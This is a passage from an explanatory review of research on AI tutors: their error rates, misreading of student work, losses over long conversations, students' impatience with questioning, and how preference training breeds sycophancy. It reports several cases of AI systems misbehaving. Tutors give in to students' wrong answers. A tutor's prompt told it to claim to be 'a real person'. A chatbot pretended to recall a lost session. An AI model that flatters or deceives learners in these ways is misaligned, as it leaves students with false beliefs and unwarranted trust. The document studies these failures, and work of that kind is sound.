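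The author who marks the real exam read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and flagged anything that was wrong or might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. A second author checked the flagged pieces. They concluded that 167 pieces (7%) had at least one error, or about 2.4 faulty pieces per student. The broad definition of error raises this figure, but any errors the first author missed would lower it, since nobody reread the unflagged feedback.

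Of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback, 137 were on wrong answers and 30 were on right ones. About 11% of all feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with about 2.6% of feedback on right answers, so the students who most needed an explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty one.

The errors were also spread unevenly across the exercises. Thirteen exercises had none, while two together accounted for at least 64 of the 167 errors. In one of these, students had to read quartiles from a new table, and GPT-4 kept using the table from earlier in the exam. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had children (1 for yes, 0 for no), and GPT-4 explained it as the number of children. GPT-4 had the solutions to both exercises but made mistakes about what the numbers in them referred to.

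Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by how easily a student would notice them. Some errors are conspicuous. For example, ten students correctly wrote that vacation spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, but were told that this was wrong and that the answer was 30 cents. In another case, feedback on a table of cat and dog owners mentioned birds and fish. Such errors mostly waste time and annoy people, although an insecure student might believe the correction to 30 cents.

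Other errors are wrong explanations that sound convincing. In eight pieces of feedback, GPT-4 mixed up ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not. In 14 others, it gave one formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained a different one. Both formulas are valid, so a quick check of either the formula or the explanation would find no error, but a beginner who tried to match the two would fail and might blame themselves. Herklotz and colleagues consider this kind of error more worrying because students can learn a false concept without noticing.

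The researchers made this division by their own judgement and did not test which errors students noticed. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of the students who had used the platform called the feedback useful. Its tone may have contributed to that rating, as the platform's instructions for GPT-4 included "consistently use positive, motivating language" and did not mention uncertainty.

### Law and spoken programming help

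Alimardani and Jane (2025), in *GenAI and the mirage of personalised learning for all*, tested a chatbot called SmartTest in a criminal law course at an Australian university in 2023. SmartTest, which ran on a GPT model, asked students prepared questions and responded to their answers by guiding them towards better ones. Its prompt contained an answer guide. Over five rounds of testing, it struggled with long problem-solving exercises, which require students to apply the law to facts in several steps. It showed some promise with short-answer questions but was still prone to inaccuracies. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI Tutors in Higher Education*, a blog summary of the study, reports misleading or incorrect feedback in up to 54% of interactions in the early rounds.

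AI did much better in a more recent comparison in law. According to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, professors from 14 law schools wrote 40 questions like those first-year students ask about contracts, and law professors then rated AI answers above those of their colleagues. This does not contradict the SmartTest result, because answering a clear question is easier than leading a student through a long problem and judging each step, and the better of two answers can still contain an error.

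Voice tutors have the added difficulty of describing code aloud, including brackets and indentation that are easier to show on a screen. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) reports an earlier study in which 14- and 15-year-olds talked to a voice tutor while learning Python. The tutor used the October 2024 preview of OpenAI's GPT-4o for live conversation and received the student's current code and the compiler's output. Of its 416 pieces of feedback, 119 (28.6%) were incorrect, and it did especially badly when putting code into words.

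One study used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a voice tutor for Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. The tutor had the task description and a live view of the screen but no solution. In a trial run without children in November 2025, a teacher planted 24 typical mistakes in Scratch projects and discussed each one with the tutor in a quiet room. The tutor made factual errors in 19 of its 124 turns (15.3%).

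### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Model and date | Task and what the tutor had | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pardos and Bhandari | ChatGPT 3.5, December 2022 | Worked solutions in algebra and statistics; problem text only | Wrong answer, wrong working or inappropriate language | 32% of problems |
| Alimardani and Jane | GPT model, 2023 | Criminal law exercises; questions and answer guide | Misleading or incorrect feedback | Up to 54% of interactions in early rounds |
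| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023 version), January 2024 | Statistics feedback; task, student's answer, scoring guidelines and solution | Anything wrong, misleading or confusing for a beginner | 7% of feedback texts |
| Jacobs and colleagues, on the Python study | GPT-4o voice preview of October 2024 | Spoken programming help; code and compiler output | Incorrect feedback | 28.6% of outputs |
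| Jacobs and colleagues, Scratch trial run | Gemini 2.5 Flash voice preview, November 2025 | Spoken programming help; task and shared screen | Factual error | 15.3% of turns |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, models of 2024–25 | Third in a series of school mathematics problems; problem and earlier conversation | Wrong solution | 9% and 16% of problems |

The rates in the last column are based on different units. If 7% of messages contain an error and errors are independent, a ten-message conversation has a 52% chance of containing at least one. So if SmartTest's "interactions" were whole conversations of about that length, the tutors behind its 54% and Munich's 7% could be about equally accurate. This comparison is weaker if errors cluster in a few conversations, but the unit of counting alone can clearly change a rate severalfold.

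The rate of faulty feedback also depends on how often students answer incorrectly. At the Munich rates, where 11% of wrong answers and 2.6% of right ones received faulty feedback, a class that gets 20% of the exercises wrong would receive faulty feedback about 4% of the time, and a class that gets 80% wrong would receive it about 9% of the time.

The number of errors found depends largely on who looks for them and how hard. In one trial of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, researchers counted five factual errors in 3,617 messages, but they checked only the messages that human supervisors had changed, so the total excludes any errors the supervisors let through. The Munich lecturers read everything and flagged even explanations that were merely confusing for a beginner.

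An answer key probably lowers the rate of false statements, but these studies cannot show by how much, because each tutor with a key also differed from the others in model, subject and task. Differences between studies also limit *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, only five of them empirical. Its reviewers did not combine the results because the designs, the models and even the definitions of hallucination varied too much.

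The oldest tutor in the table is four years old and the newest dates from late 2025, so none of the rates applies to models released in the second half of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors on school problems, as Gemini 3 Flash's average of 97% on unpublished physics questions suggests. It is less clear how much they have improved at tasks like the one with the two tables in Munich, where the tutor had the solution but misread what it referred to.

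A school can estimate its chatbot tutor's current error rate by having a teacher check a sample of replies. If the teacher finds no errors in 100 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a tutor with that rate would give 100 error-free replies in a row about 5% of the time. The sample should also cover many exercises, because the Munich errors were concentrated in a few.

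## When the tutor misreads the student's work or the course

In the Munich statistics exam, GPT-4 had the lecturers' solution to a question about quartiles and still used the wrong table. Besides having the right answer, a tutor has to see what the student wrote, decide whether there is a mistake, find it, and work out why the student made it. Its help then has to suit the course and the conversation so far.

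If the tutor fails to recognise a mistake in the student's work (a missed error), the student may carry on with a wrong method. If it reports a mistake that is not there (a false diagnosis), the student may "correct" work that was right. Both can happen even when everything the tutor states about the subject is true.

### Handwritten work

Students often send chatbots photographs of their work. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 on 2,030 images of handwritten mathematics from an online learning platform. The models answered questions about what was on the page and whether the work was correct.

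Every model described work with mistakes less accurately than correct work. Among answers to the same problem, the gap ranged from 6 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10 for Llama 4 Scout. Untidy writing does not explain this gap. One of the researchers redrew 336 of the answers with a digital pen, and the gap remained in all four models tested on the clean versions, though it narrowed in three.

Models seem to misread student work partly because they fill in the expected answer. In one problem, students drew squares to stand for cups of red paint. One student incorrectly drew 12 squares, but a model reported 9, the number in a correct drawing. A tutor that misread the page this way would miss the student's mistake. When the four models described mistaken work wrongly, 29–35% of those descriptions matched what most of the successful students had drawn.

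The models scored lowest on questions about whether the student's work was correct. Adding a teacher's written description of the page raised these scores, but they stayed below the scores on other kinds of question, so poor reading of the image is only part of the problem. Some models reported too many mistakes and others too few, and this varied even among models from the same company.

### Finding and locating mistakes

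Many tests of whether a chatbot can find a mistake use typed conversations from the BEA 2025 shared task, a research competition on judging AI tutors' replies. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analyses 296 of these conversations, with 2,444 replies by human tutors and seven models. Human raters had marked whether each reply recognised the student's mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance, and made the next step clear. On the four ratings together, the larger models came close to expert tutors.

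In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had four commercial models reply to conversations from the same data.

| Share of replies that | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the mistake | 91.5% | 98% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Located it | 72.5% | 75.5% | 78% | 77.5% |
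| Gave guidance | 85.5% | 90% | 90% | 90.5% |
| Made the next step clear | 46.5% | 59.5% | 63.5% | 54% |

A small language model scored these replies. It was trained on the BEA ratings and on 12,150 replies that Claude Opus 4.7 had written to be good, average or poor. When tested, it chose the correct grade out of three 92% of the time for whether a reply recognised a mistake, but only 81% of the time for whether it located the mistake. Differences of a few points between the chatbots therefore mean little. All four chatbots scored about 20 points lower on locating mistakes than on recognising them, but this gap could also appear if the scoring model graded location too strictly.

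The scores for recognising mistakes are less impressive than they look. Every conversation in this data is built around a student's mistake or confusion (*AITutor-EvalKit*, 2025), so a tutor that replied "Not quite" to everything would recognise 100% of the mistakes.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, found that this kind of data can reward a tutor for getting worse. They gave five small open models either a student's last message alone or the whole conversation. With the whole conversation, the models called answers wrong 80% of the time instead of 56%. They caught more of the real mistakes (79% instead of 57%) but accepted far fewer of the right answers (20% instead of 44%). If every answer in a test is wrong, that change looks like progress. In the set Lee and colleagues used for these figures, three quarters of the answers were right, so the accuracy was

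0.75 × 0.444 + 0.25 × 0.565 = 0.47 with the last message alone, and

0.75 × 0.202 + 0.25 × 0.793 = 0.35 with the whole conversation.

These models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the commercial models in the table are probably much better at accepting right answers. The BEA scores don't measure this, because the data include no right answers from students.

### The reason for a mistake

A student who gets a division problem wrong may have multiplied instead, made an arithmetic slip, or misunderstood what division is. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell such causes apart. They took 100 moments from recorded lessons at Third Space Learning, an online tutoring company. Two researchers assigned each moment one of five causes, or "not applicable" if the transcript held too little evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash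 and Claude Opus 5 then did the same.

The models agreed with the final human labels at 0.52 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two researchers had agreed with each other about as well (0.59) before they discussed their differences, so the task is hard for people too. But the models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.76 to 0.78, because they tended to make the same mistake of concluding too often that the student lacked a concept. Giving a newer Gemini model the maximum amount of reasoning made no difference.

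The models also gave a diagnosis more often than the researchers did. The researchers found too little evidence for one in 21 of the 100 cases, while each model gave that answer in only 9 or 10. In one of the 21 cases, a student correctly stated two steps of a division before the recording became unclear, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. They also diagnosed a conceptual gap for 61% of arithmetic slips, although the sample had only six slips. A student who has made a slip may then get a lesson on something they already understand, as the girl reading with Amira did. One tutor the researchers interviewed worried that students corrected this way would come to believe "I'm bad at math".

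A tutor with too little evidence can ask the student to explain. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun found that the models in the BEA data generally did this less than expert tutors, even though the models wrote longer replies.

A correct diagnosis also doesn't help if the tutor doesn't act on it. Lee and colleagues gave their small tutoring models a student's actual misconception, a wrong one, or none. Simulated students, played by GPT-5-mini, then solved a follow-up problem 77% of the time when the tutor had the correct diagnosis, 81% when it had a wrong one and 79% when it had none. These differences were not statistically significant. The tutors may not have used the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have overcome the misconception regardless of what the tutor did. Only a test with real students could settle which, and it would be hard to justify deliberately giving their tutors false diagnoses.

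### Feedback on a foreign language

Language tutors often have to infer what a student meant to write and why it came out wrong. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) analyses how feedback fails, using part of L2-Bench, a benchmark for AI in language education. In one example, a student gets a past-tense verb wrong. The student may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context, or may have forgotten to match the verb to its subject. Each cause needs different help, and a tutor that confidently picks the wrong one can reinforce the misunderstanding.

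A tutor that checks only grammar can miss other problems, such as a job application that is grammatically correct but too informal to send. A model trained mainly on certain varieties of English may also "correct" usage that is normal in another. An experienced teacher can predict many mistakes from a student's first language, since habits of word order and article use carry over, but a chatbot may have no information about which language that is.

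Accurate feedback can still do little good. A tutor that corrects every small slip may leave a student anxious and unable to tell which ones matter, and one that only returns a corrected text doesn't help the student spot the next mistake. Knight and colleagues, most of whom work at Oxford University Press, saw failures like these in preliminary tests of leading models. They give no error rates, so their work can help readers recognize these failures but not estimate how common they are. L2-Bench also does not yet cover conversations longer than one exchange.

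### The course and the earlier conversation

A chatbot has only the course information that someone gives it, and it can overlook even that. Some exercises in the Munich exam built on the previous one, so the lecturers supplied an intermediate value for students who had not solved it. Herklotz and colleagues found several cases in which GPT-4 ignored this option and treated answers that used the supplied value as wrong.

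Students often give a chatbot a problem piece by piece, which models also handle badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared models' results on complete tasks with their results on the same tasks split into short messages. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the melting comes up only in the last of five messages. A chatbot that answers after the fourth will say 3 hours and then have to abandon that answer.

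Across six kinds of task, 15 models did 39% worse on average when the information came in pieces. (The paper also reports a drop from 90% to 65%, a relative fall of only 28%.) Performance dropped even in two-message conversations. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much larger. They tended to guess at missing details, answer too early, and rely too heavily on that early answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a similar effect in later models, where a mistake in one reply stays in the conversation and leads to more.

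Laban and colleagues tested models that are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that accuracy fell by up to about 30% when users changed what they wanted partway through. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, some from 2026, that looked up documents before answering, as a tutor with course materials might. Splitting a question across several messages made the answers 11.7% worse on average if the search used all the user's messages, and 16.3% worse if it used only the latest. Restating the earlier information nearly closed the gap for some of the search systems. These losses are smaller than the 39% from 2025, but the tasks differed, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

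None of these experiments involved real students, though *MMTutorBench* (2025) did include a small test of tutoring over several turns. In the second turn, GPT-5 scored 0.87 out of 1 for understanding the student's problem and 0.18 for not giving away too much of the solution. In the third, the first score was 0.91, but the second fell to 0.09.

Students may also expect a chatbot to remember previous sessions when it can't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user whose laptop had died during a conversation about physics. When the user mentioned this in a new session, the chatbot offered to continue, although it had no record of the earlier conversation.

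### A voice tutor in Scratch lessons

In December 2025, Jacobs and colleagues tested all these abilities at once by having 23 children use their Scratch tutor in class. The children were 9 to 13 years old, attended a German lower secondary school, and had had six Scratch lessons. Each child wore a headset and shared the Scratch window with the tutor, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for about 45 minutes. They spent most of that time making a cat walk in a square and a starfish move with the arrow keys. The tutor had instructions not to reveal the solution.

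The researchers classified 1,170 tutor turns, leaving out small talk and turns that a child had cut off early. They judged that 603 of the 1,170 were about an error.

| Turns that concerned an error | Trial run with an adult (51 turns) | Classroom (603 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Error fully identified | 60.8% | 25.0% |
| Error only hinted at | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| Error missed | 15.7% | 61.5% |
| False diagnosis | 11.8% | 8.0% |

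In 48 of the 603 classroom turns, the tutor diagnosed an error where there was none. In one of these, it told a child to use a "change x by" block that was already in the program. The other 555 turns involved a real error, and the tutor missed it in 371 of them (67%). When the tutor identified a specific place in the program as the problem, it was right 127 times and wrong 82 times.

These problems were hard to notice from the way the tutor spoke. It sounded natural in 97.9% of the 1,170 turns, and in 95.8% it was clear what the child should do or think about next. In one conversation, a child answered "yes" to a question, and the tutor told the child that the blocks were nested correctly, although the screen showed that they were not.

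The 61.5% miss rate is a share of turns, not of errors. If a tutor overlooks one error for nine turns and identifies it in the tenth, its miss rate is 90%. A turn about something else can also count as a miss. When a child changed a step size to 20, the tutor called this a good idea and asked what happened when the program ran. The researchers coded the reply as factually correct but also as a missed error. A good human tutor may also deal with one thing at a time, and would have some misses under this rule.

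The result also varied widely between children. The share of missed errors ranged from 0% to 82% per session and was at least half in 15 of the 23 sessions. The session with no missed errors had 11 false diagnoses. The researcher who did most of the coding had also taught the classes and run the trial. A colleague reviewed the coding, but the paper gives no measure of agreement between independent coders.

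The same coding rules produced a much lower miss rate in the trial run, so the rules can't explain the difference. In the trial, the teacher described each planted mistake to the tutor and kept asking where it was, which told the tutor from the start that something was wrong. The children mostly gave short answers, with a median of six words, and "yes" was the most common. They interrupted the tutor 220 times, and their microphones picked up other voices. Google had also updated the model between the two tests. The researchers could not tell whether the tutor's mistakes came from the screen images, the children's speech or something else.

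Errors about Scratch in general were probably not the main reason. The tutor made a central factual error in 17.0% of classroom turns, slightly more than the 15.3% in the trial. But it gave a wrong instruction in 19.7% of classroom turns, up from 7.3% in the trial.

Only 54 of the children's 1,216 spoken prompts (4.4%) corrected the tutor, and some of those were about its pace, such as "I am not finished". A video had warned the children that the tutor could be wrong, but 9 of the 23 (39.1%) said afterwards that they trusted its answers to always be correct. Seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense. These shares are rough because there were so few children.

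### Why classroom results differ from benchmark scores

A text version of Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised every mistake in the BEA conversations, while the voice version missed most of those in the Scratch lessons. The voice version may be a weaker model, but the tests were also very different. A BEA conversation normally ends with the student typing a wrong answer or expressing confusion, and the tutor has to write one reply. In the Scratch lessons, the mistake was in the blocks on the screen, and the child might not have mentioned it. The researchers also checked every turn.

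The students in benchmarks are also unusually cooperative. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 9,000 chats from benchmarks and real use. GPT-5-mini rated how far each student followed the tutor's hints and questions, from −1 for students who set their own agenda to +1 for students who went along with the tutor's. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 79% of its scores.

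Average scores in the four benchmark collections were between 0.59 and 0.80. In two of them, including MathDial, the source of some of the BEA conversations, a program or actor played the student. Real students using chatbots designed to guide them averaged 0.30 and 0.36 in two university collections and 0.68 in a Khan Academy collection, but the Khan Academy collection consists of selected examples of good use. Students using chatbots not designed to guide them averaged about zero. Students cooperated only slightly more when the chatbot gave more guidance.

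Students who ignore a tutor's questions give it less information for diagnosing their problem. Neagu and colleagues point out that some have good reasons. A student stuck for hours may need a direct answer more than another hint. Students also leave a chat and return much later with a different topic, so the tutor may be relying on earlier messages that no longer apply.

But this doesn't explain the Scratch results, because those children did cooperate. About 91% of their prompts were replies to the tutor. However, a one-word reply contains almost no information about a program, and a child who says "yes" may not have understood the question. Older students can be just as brief, or may not use the tutor when they need it. Asher and colleagues report that in the Khanmigo trial, the median student used the tutor in only 17% of sessions where they got something wrong. About one message in seven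 (14.5%) contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

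## Frustration, tone and giving in to wrong answers

When a child in the Scratch lessons said "yes", a teacher sitting nearby could have seen whether the child was looking at the right block or had lost interest. Human tutors use such signs to tell whether a student is impatient, discouraged, or confident but wrong. An impatient student who understands the material should move on, a discouraged one may need an easier step, and one who is confident but wrong needs a plain correction.

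A text chatbot can't see these signs, and all three students might type "ok". In a story on the Colorado news site KRDO, Bibi Groot of the mathematics platform Eedi points out that an off-the-shelf chatbot also has no information about what the student has mastered, so it can't adapt its approach as a human tutor would.

Some students don't type anything. According to the Stanford SCALE Initiative article, the brother of the girl who stumbled over "usually" while reading with Amira never gave the program a chance. The same article cites a Stanford brief arguing that the tutoring programmes with good evidence behind them depend on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged".

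More information about the student might help. Adelaide University's *Could AI help students feel better about learning maths* describes research suggesting that AI could detect signs of anxiety or disengagement in a student's inputs and adapt before these feelings grow. The researchers say this depends on giving the system the right data and goals.

### What teachers changed in an AI tutor's messages

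*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and Eedi that recorded what experienced teachers thought an AI tutor got wrong in dealing with students. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. Whenever a student got the first question of a short mathematics unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, this was a prewritten hint that matched their wrong answer. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and for each chat the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching.

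Seventeen qualified teachers did the human tutoring and also supervised LearnLM. They read each of its drafts, then sent, edited or replaced it. They sent 76.4% of 3,617 drafts with no more than two characters changed, including 74.4% with no changes at all. The smallest edits nearly always removed or changed an emoji.

The researchers sorted the 926 edits by their main purpose. The largest group, 44.3%, changed the pace of the conversation, so about one draft in nine was edited for this reason. Usually the student had found the right answer and LearnLM kept asking questions. In one case it congratulated a student and then asked why option A was correct. The teacher replaced the question with a one-sentence explanation. All five teachers the researchers interviewed raised the problem, and one described the typical student's reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"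 Another recalled that students often became frustrated and lost all interest in the question.

A further 19.5% of the edits changed the tone. Teachers added personal touches, such as greeting a student they had helped before. LearnLM could not do this because its prompt contained nothing about past sessions. Teachers also removed emojis, which one teacher thought looked "a bit fake" to students.

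LearnLM's instructions probably caused some of these problems. They called for "a creative variety of emojis". Once a student had the answer, they also allowed LearnLM to end the chat or to "dig deeper" in case the student was guessing. Better instructions could easily remove the emojis. The pacing problem is harder to fix, because the tutor has to judge whether a right answer was a guess and how much patience the student has left. The researchers call this balance a fundamental challenge for current AI systems.

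The students may also have been more patient than they would be with an obvious chatbot. The prompt told LearnLM to hide that it was a bot and included a sample reply telling rude students that they were "speaking to a real person". The screen looked the same whoever wrote the messages, although the consent process had warned students that their tutors might use AI.

The trial is less informative about accuracy, because the teachers' later review left out the 2,691 drafts they had sent unchanged. The review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Three of the errors misreported the student's answer. In one, the student had chosen "Impossible" and LearnLM responded as if the choice had been "Certain".

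The count also depends on what qualifies as an error. Another 33.6% of the edits, about 310 messages, improved "factual or contextual clarity", and the count of five excluded nearly all of these. One such draft asked a student what "subtracting 0 from 20" meant in the context of a graph, and the teacher changed the question to how many students were in the class. The Munich lecturers used a broader definition and would probably have flagged some of these drafts.

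### What the students learned

The researchers measured learning by whether students corrected the original mistake, got any later question in the unit right, and got the first question of the next unit right. The last measure is the best sign of lasting learning because the topic was new and students had no help with it. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

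| After a wrong answer, students got right | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question on the second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any later question in the unit, including the second try | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

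On the next unit, students did 5.5 percentage points better after tutoring by LearnLM than after tutoring by a human, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, so an advantage is likely, but the data are also compatible with no advantage. Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned* goes further and states that the AI tutor outperformed the human experts. It also doesn't establish how much of the result came from the teachers' editing.

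Groot's working explanation, reported in the Eedi article, is that LearnLM asked students to work out where they had gone wrong, while the human tutors quickly diagnosed the misconception and fixed it. If this is right, the questions that annoyed students may also have helped them learn. The trial cannot test this because the teachers removed many questions that seemed likely to annoy students.

The comparison may also leave out students who gave up, because the next-unit measure includes only those who went on to that unit the same day. The published counts imply that students did so after 328 of 467 LearnLM sessions (70%) and 376 of 504 sessions with human tutors (75%). The gap could easily be chance, and some students stopped because they had reached the end of a sequence of units. But the measure would exclude the students served worst by long questioning if it drove them away.

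The comparison with hints probably favours tutoring a little. When students cancelled a chat before the tutor's first message, the platform gave them a hint and the researchers counted them in the hint group. Some of them may have been the least patient students.

LearnLM also had far more help than a general chatbot gets. Each wrong option in Eedi's questions corresponds to a known misconception, and the prompt gave LearnLM the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. LearnLM therefore did not have to diagnose the mistake, which other tutors often failed to do. The researchers caution that the results provide little evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where answers are less clear-cut.

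The trial provides almost no direct evidence about how students felt. Only 27 answered the final survey. Those with a tutor rated the help 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for those with hints, but the intervals overlap widely and the paper does not report ratings for LearnLM and the human tutors separately. A larger trial registered by Brazão (2026), *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, may fill this gap. It is designed to compare human tutors with AI tutors that do or do not receive the student's history, and to measure motivation and attitudes to learning from mistakes.

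### When students lose patience with questions

Students have resisted Socratic prompting elsewhere too. In the two-year trial in Tennessee, Khanmigo coached students instead of giving answers, and most used it little. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that access to Khanmigo did not improve mathematics performance beyond what Khan Academy practice alone achieved.

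*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a design study of AI tutors for students facing China's entrance exams, found that students under severe time pressure resisted sequences of questions they could not skip. The researchers responded with a layered interface instead of a purely conversational one, on the principle that students need a quick overview before slow reasoning.

The same study found that chatbots have an emotional advantage. Students may be too embarrassed to ask a second or third question in front of teachers or classmates. A chatbot cannot see when they are discouraged, but it lets them ask in private, without anyone looking disappointed.

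In *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), researchers watched high school students use AI that acted as a tutor, worked alongside them or solved the problem for them. Students showed significantly more signs of stress with the tutor than in the other two modes, and they also processed the material more actively. The stress ratings came from observed behaviour, not physical measurements, so some of what looked like stress may have been ordinary effort.

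Developers therefore can't simply remove whatever students find uncomfortable, or assume that withholding answers will make students think. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes live experiments with Khanmigo in which one change to the prompts cut the rate at which it gave away final answers by 85.5% (±5.6). Students' cognitive engagement also fell, by 18.1% (±7.5). Some students may have stopped trying when they no longer got the answer, but the figures don't show why engagement fell.

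### Effort and stress with a teacher, an AI tutor and web search

In the Eedi trial, teachers acted as intermediaries between LearnLM and the students, so the trial can't show how students respond to an AI tutor on its own. Ennion and McLellan of the University of Cambridge tested this at an English sixth-form college, and the British Journal of Educational Technology published their paper in November 2026.

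In *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025), students chose how many of eight mathematics questions to attempt. The questions were harder than A-level students would normally manage. Ennion randomly assigned each student one of three kinds of help: a human teacher, the open web, or Tutor Me, an AI tutor based on a simplified version of Khanmigo.

A report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which 东方财富网 (2026) carried as *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, gives the main results. The students were 16 to 18 years old and worked in two 20-minute rounds. Both the teacher and the AI tutor gave hints without revealing answers, and the students who searched the web had AI features turned off. The analysis covered answers from 149 students and 154 valid questionnaires.

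Students with the teacher solved the most problems overall, and their ratings of the task's difficulty fell the most between rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort in the second round than students with the teacher. Willingness to take on hard problems afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups and depended mainly on how much students had liked a challenge to begin with.

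After the task, 5.8% of the students with the teacher said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those who searched the web. These percentages fit 3 of 52, 10 of 52 and 16 of 50 students. By a rough calculation, if stress were equally common with the teacher and the AI tutor, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The difference between the AI tutor and web search could also be due to chance, but the difference between the teacher and web search is clearly too large for that.

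More effort is not clearly a good result either. Ennion thinks the AI tutor helped students keep going, while the teacher was better at noticing when they were confused or frustrated and adjusting. But students may also have reported more effort because the AI tutor's help was less useful and left them with more to do. Downes (2026), commenting on *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, considers two explanations for why students had an easier time with the teacher. Human tutors may motivate and challenge students better, or machines may offer a different kind of support.

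These results don't necessarily conflict with LearnLM's. Eedi's students were correcting one known mistake at a time, and a teacher corrected the pace and tone of LearnLM's messages before students saw them. The students in Ennion and McLellan's study faced long, unfamiliar problems, and no one edited the AI tutor's replies. That study covered a single school and 40 minutes of work, so it is weak evidence about students who use a chatbot all year.

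Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) describes an AI tool that struggled to give students high-quality feedback.

### How training can reward agreement

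A tutor can also respond too readily to a student's feelings. If a student insists on a wrong answer or asks not to hear bad news, the most comforting reply may be false. This sycophancy can come from training chatbots on people's preferences.

In a common training method, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and is then used to score new replies. Developers adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies, while limiting how much its behaviour changes.

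Suppose a student has made a mistake and the chatbot can either correct it or agree. If a share *a* of raters prefers the correction, then ideal training of this kind gives

odds of correcting after training = odds before training × (*a*/(1 − *a*))^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour, and a smaller β allows more change. Imagine a chatbot that corrects the mistake nine times in ten, which is odds of 9 to 1, and raters of whom only 40% prefer the correction. With β = 0.2, the new odds are 9 × (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 1.2 to 1. The chatbot now corrects the mistake only 54% of the time. If 60% of raters had preferred the correction, it would do so almost 99% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

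This kind of training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. It rewards honesty when raters recognise the mistake and value the correction, but raters who can't tell which reply is right may choose the friendlier one.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* that agreeableness is a worse problem in tutoring, because students trust the tutor and seldom verify what it tells them. Research on learning suggests that students often have to face evidence that conflicts with a misconception before they give it up. A tutor that plays down the conflict may please the student but leave the misconception in place.

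### Testing whether a tutor gives in

Kasneci and Kasneci built a benchmark called EduFrameTrap from 360 misconceptions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. One language model wrote the misconceptions and another checked them. In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

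The student pushes back by defending the mistake with technical language that belongs in a more advanced setting (such as an appeal to relativity in a lesson on basic mechanics), claiming authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or pleading with the tutor ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). The student states the misconception tentatively, plainly or assertively.

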